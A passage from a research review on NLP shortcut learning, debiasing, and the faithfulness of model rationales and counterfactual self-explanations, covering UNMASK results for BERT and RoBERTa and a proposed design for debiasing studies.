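The table shows five of the ten patterns. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability, BERT (points) | BERT exploits it | RoBERTa exploits it |
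|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There" or a form of "be" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

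BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, so a correlation in the data does not show that a particular model uses it. The average change in the last row was larger than in the row above, but the test had only 27 edited pairs, too few to detect a small effect reliably, so the result is less conclusive than it looks.

A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. However, the code that checks the edits only detects words on its list. In the researchers' example, GPT-4o was meant to remove the negation from a sentence about temples in Nepal, but it replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The list includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the edit passed although the sentence still contains a negation. Such edits could make the measured effect too small. Removing several patterns at once could make it too large,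 because the combined change is attributed to each pattern.

Debiasing with these patterns made the classifiers more robust. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% with a form of product of experts, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. On online comments, BERT's accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about as high as earlier work had achieved with hand-labelled groups.

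The researchers also repeated the edits after debiasing. For the four methods they checked on BERT, the average effect of removing a pattern fell by 52% to 62%, so the models still partly relied on the patterns. The largest reduction came from retraining only the final layer, which also lowered BERT's accuracy on neutral pairs with a negation from 62.1% to 37.9%. A smaller effect therefore does not by itself show that a model has improved.

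*UNMASK* found no exploited features in sentiment classification. It selected ten patterns from each of two film-review datasets, including "excellent" and "stupid", that correlated strongly with the labels, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. When the researchers debiased a model on eight of these patterns anyway, accuracy on similar reviews fell from 92.1% to 91.9% with the final layer retrained. Accuracy rose slightly on one other sentiment dataset and fell on two, by up to 3.7 points. These sentiment results come from one training run.

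The test shows only that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words. BERT may still use "excellent" when it is present. The edit had to preserve the sentiment, so GPT-4o would have replaced the word with other praise, and a good classifier should give the same answer. A faithful rationale should still include "excellent", since the word is real evidence. The test also covers only the patterns that GPT-4o proposed. Bastings and colleagues cite work showing that BERT sentiment models learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" in film reviews, but none of the ten patterns for that dataset was a numerical rating.

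The result still helps in deciding when to debias. If a model doesn't exploit a shortcut, removing correlated words can't improve its rationales and may make it ignore good evidence, as may have happened with Brandl and colleagues' medical biographies. *UNMASK* can't confirm this because it did not score any rationales or attributions.

### Explanations that look better and predict worse

The remaining danger is that an explanation moves closer to human judgement while becoming less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found this in some of the ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models they studied on film reviews and natural language inference. The models had 1 to 72 billion parameters.

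The researchers asked each model to classify a text, edit the text as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classify the edited version. Faithfulness is the share of edits that changed the answer. Agreement with people is the share of edits that fall inside the evidence annotators marked. In the rationale-guided version, the model first listed the words behind its answer and could then change only those words.

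Larger models scored higher on both faithfulness and agreement, with rank correlations with size of 0.87 and 0.78. Each doubling in size came with about 12 more points of faithfulness and 3 more of agreement. Of the three prompts, the rationale-guided prompt gave the highest agreement in 15 of 20 settings. The table compares it with the basic prompt for the larger models, in per cent.

| | Answer changed, basic | Answer changed, rationale-guided | Agreement, basic | Agreement, rationale-guided |
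|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 73.9 | 40.1 | 44.7 |
| Reviews, Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 82.4 | 42.5 | 60.2 |
| Reviews, Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 82.9 | 54.3 | 59.8 |
| Reviews, Llama 70B | 82.4 | 89.4 | 43.9 | 58.4 |
| Inference, Qwen 14B | 84.4 | 83.8 | 46.6 | 53.3 |
| Inference, Qwen 32B | 94.7 | 90.3 | 46.0 | 50.7 |
| Inference, Qwen 72B | 93.7 | 92.0 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Inference, Llama 70B | 87.2 | 87.3 | 48.5 | 52.6 |

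For the Qwen models in the table, agreement rose and faithfulness fell every time. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude more generally that the rationale-guided prompt lowers faithfulness, but their results are more mixed. Faithfulness was lower than with the basic prompt in only 9 of the 20 settings, and lower in 13 settings than with a prompt that kept the original classification in the conversation.

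The faithfulness measure is also crude. A model that rewrites a harsh review as a kind one will change almost any classifier's answer, whichever words the classifier relied on. Larger models are better at making such edits, which may explain part of their advantage. The rationale-guided prompt restricts what the model can change, so some of the prompt's failures may come from edits that were too small.

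Most of the debiasing results in earlier sections come from BERT, RoBERTa or smaller recurrent networks, and this study gives little reason to expect similar results from large language models. Even within the Qwen family, the same prompt raised faithfulness on film reviews by 16 points for the 7B model and lowered it by 11 points for the 72B model. Models also differ in which shortcuts they use, as BERT and RoBERTa did in *UNMASK*.

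The better results for larger models don't show that they need less debiasing, because Kalyvas and colleagues neither planted shortcuts nor debiased anything. Researchers can still run the tests on a model of any size, because editing the input and comparing the answers requires no access to the model's internal representations.

### A minimal design for a convincing study

These tests suggest what a study needs in order to show that debiasing improved the rationales because it improved the model:

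1. **A verified shortcut.** The researchers plant one, or find one by editing texts, and confirm that the original model relies on it. They also train a comparison model on data without the shortcut.
2. **A behavioural test before and after debiasing.** They remove or reverse the shortcut in texts that debiasing didn't use, and measure how the predictions change. They also report accuracy on ordinary texts and on texts where the shortcut points to the wrong answer.
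3. **Two different attribution methods.** Both should find the shortcut in the original model and leave it out for the comparison model. Neither should have been part of the training loss. If they disagree after debiasing, a third method can help to show which one is the outlier.
4. **Both kinds of score.** The researchers report agreement with annotators alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and compute the latter two with the model they are explaining. They also report how often the shortcut appears in the rationale.

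Several training runs are also necessary, because many gains in this field are smaller than the differences between runs. The results of the behavioural test and the rationales can then combine in four ways.

| Effect of the shortcut on predictions | Shortcut in the rationales | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Becomes rarer | The model and its rationales both improved |
| Stays the same | Becomes rarer | The explanation hides the shortcut |
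| Falls | Stays as common | The attribution method raises a false alarm, or some reliance remains |
| Stays the same | Stays as common | Debiasing failed |

A select-then-predict model needs a slightly different test, in which researchers edit the full text rather than the rationale, because the extractor may encode gender in its choice of words. The model also supplies its own rationale, so attribution methods are useful mainly for checking which words influenced the extractor.

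Two earlier experiments come close to this design. Chang and colleagues planted punctuation in film reviews, and Brandl and colleagues made gender a shortcut in biographies. Neither experiment includes a comparison with human rationales.
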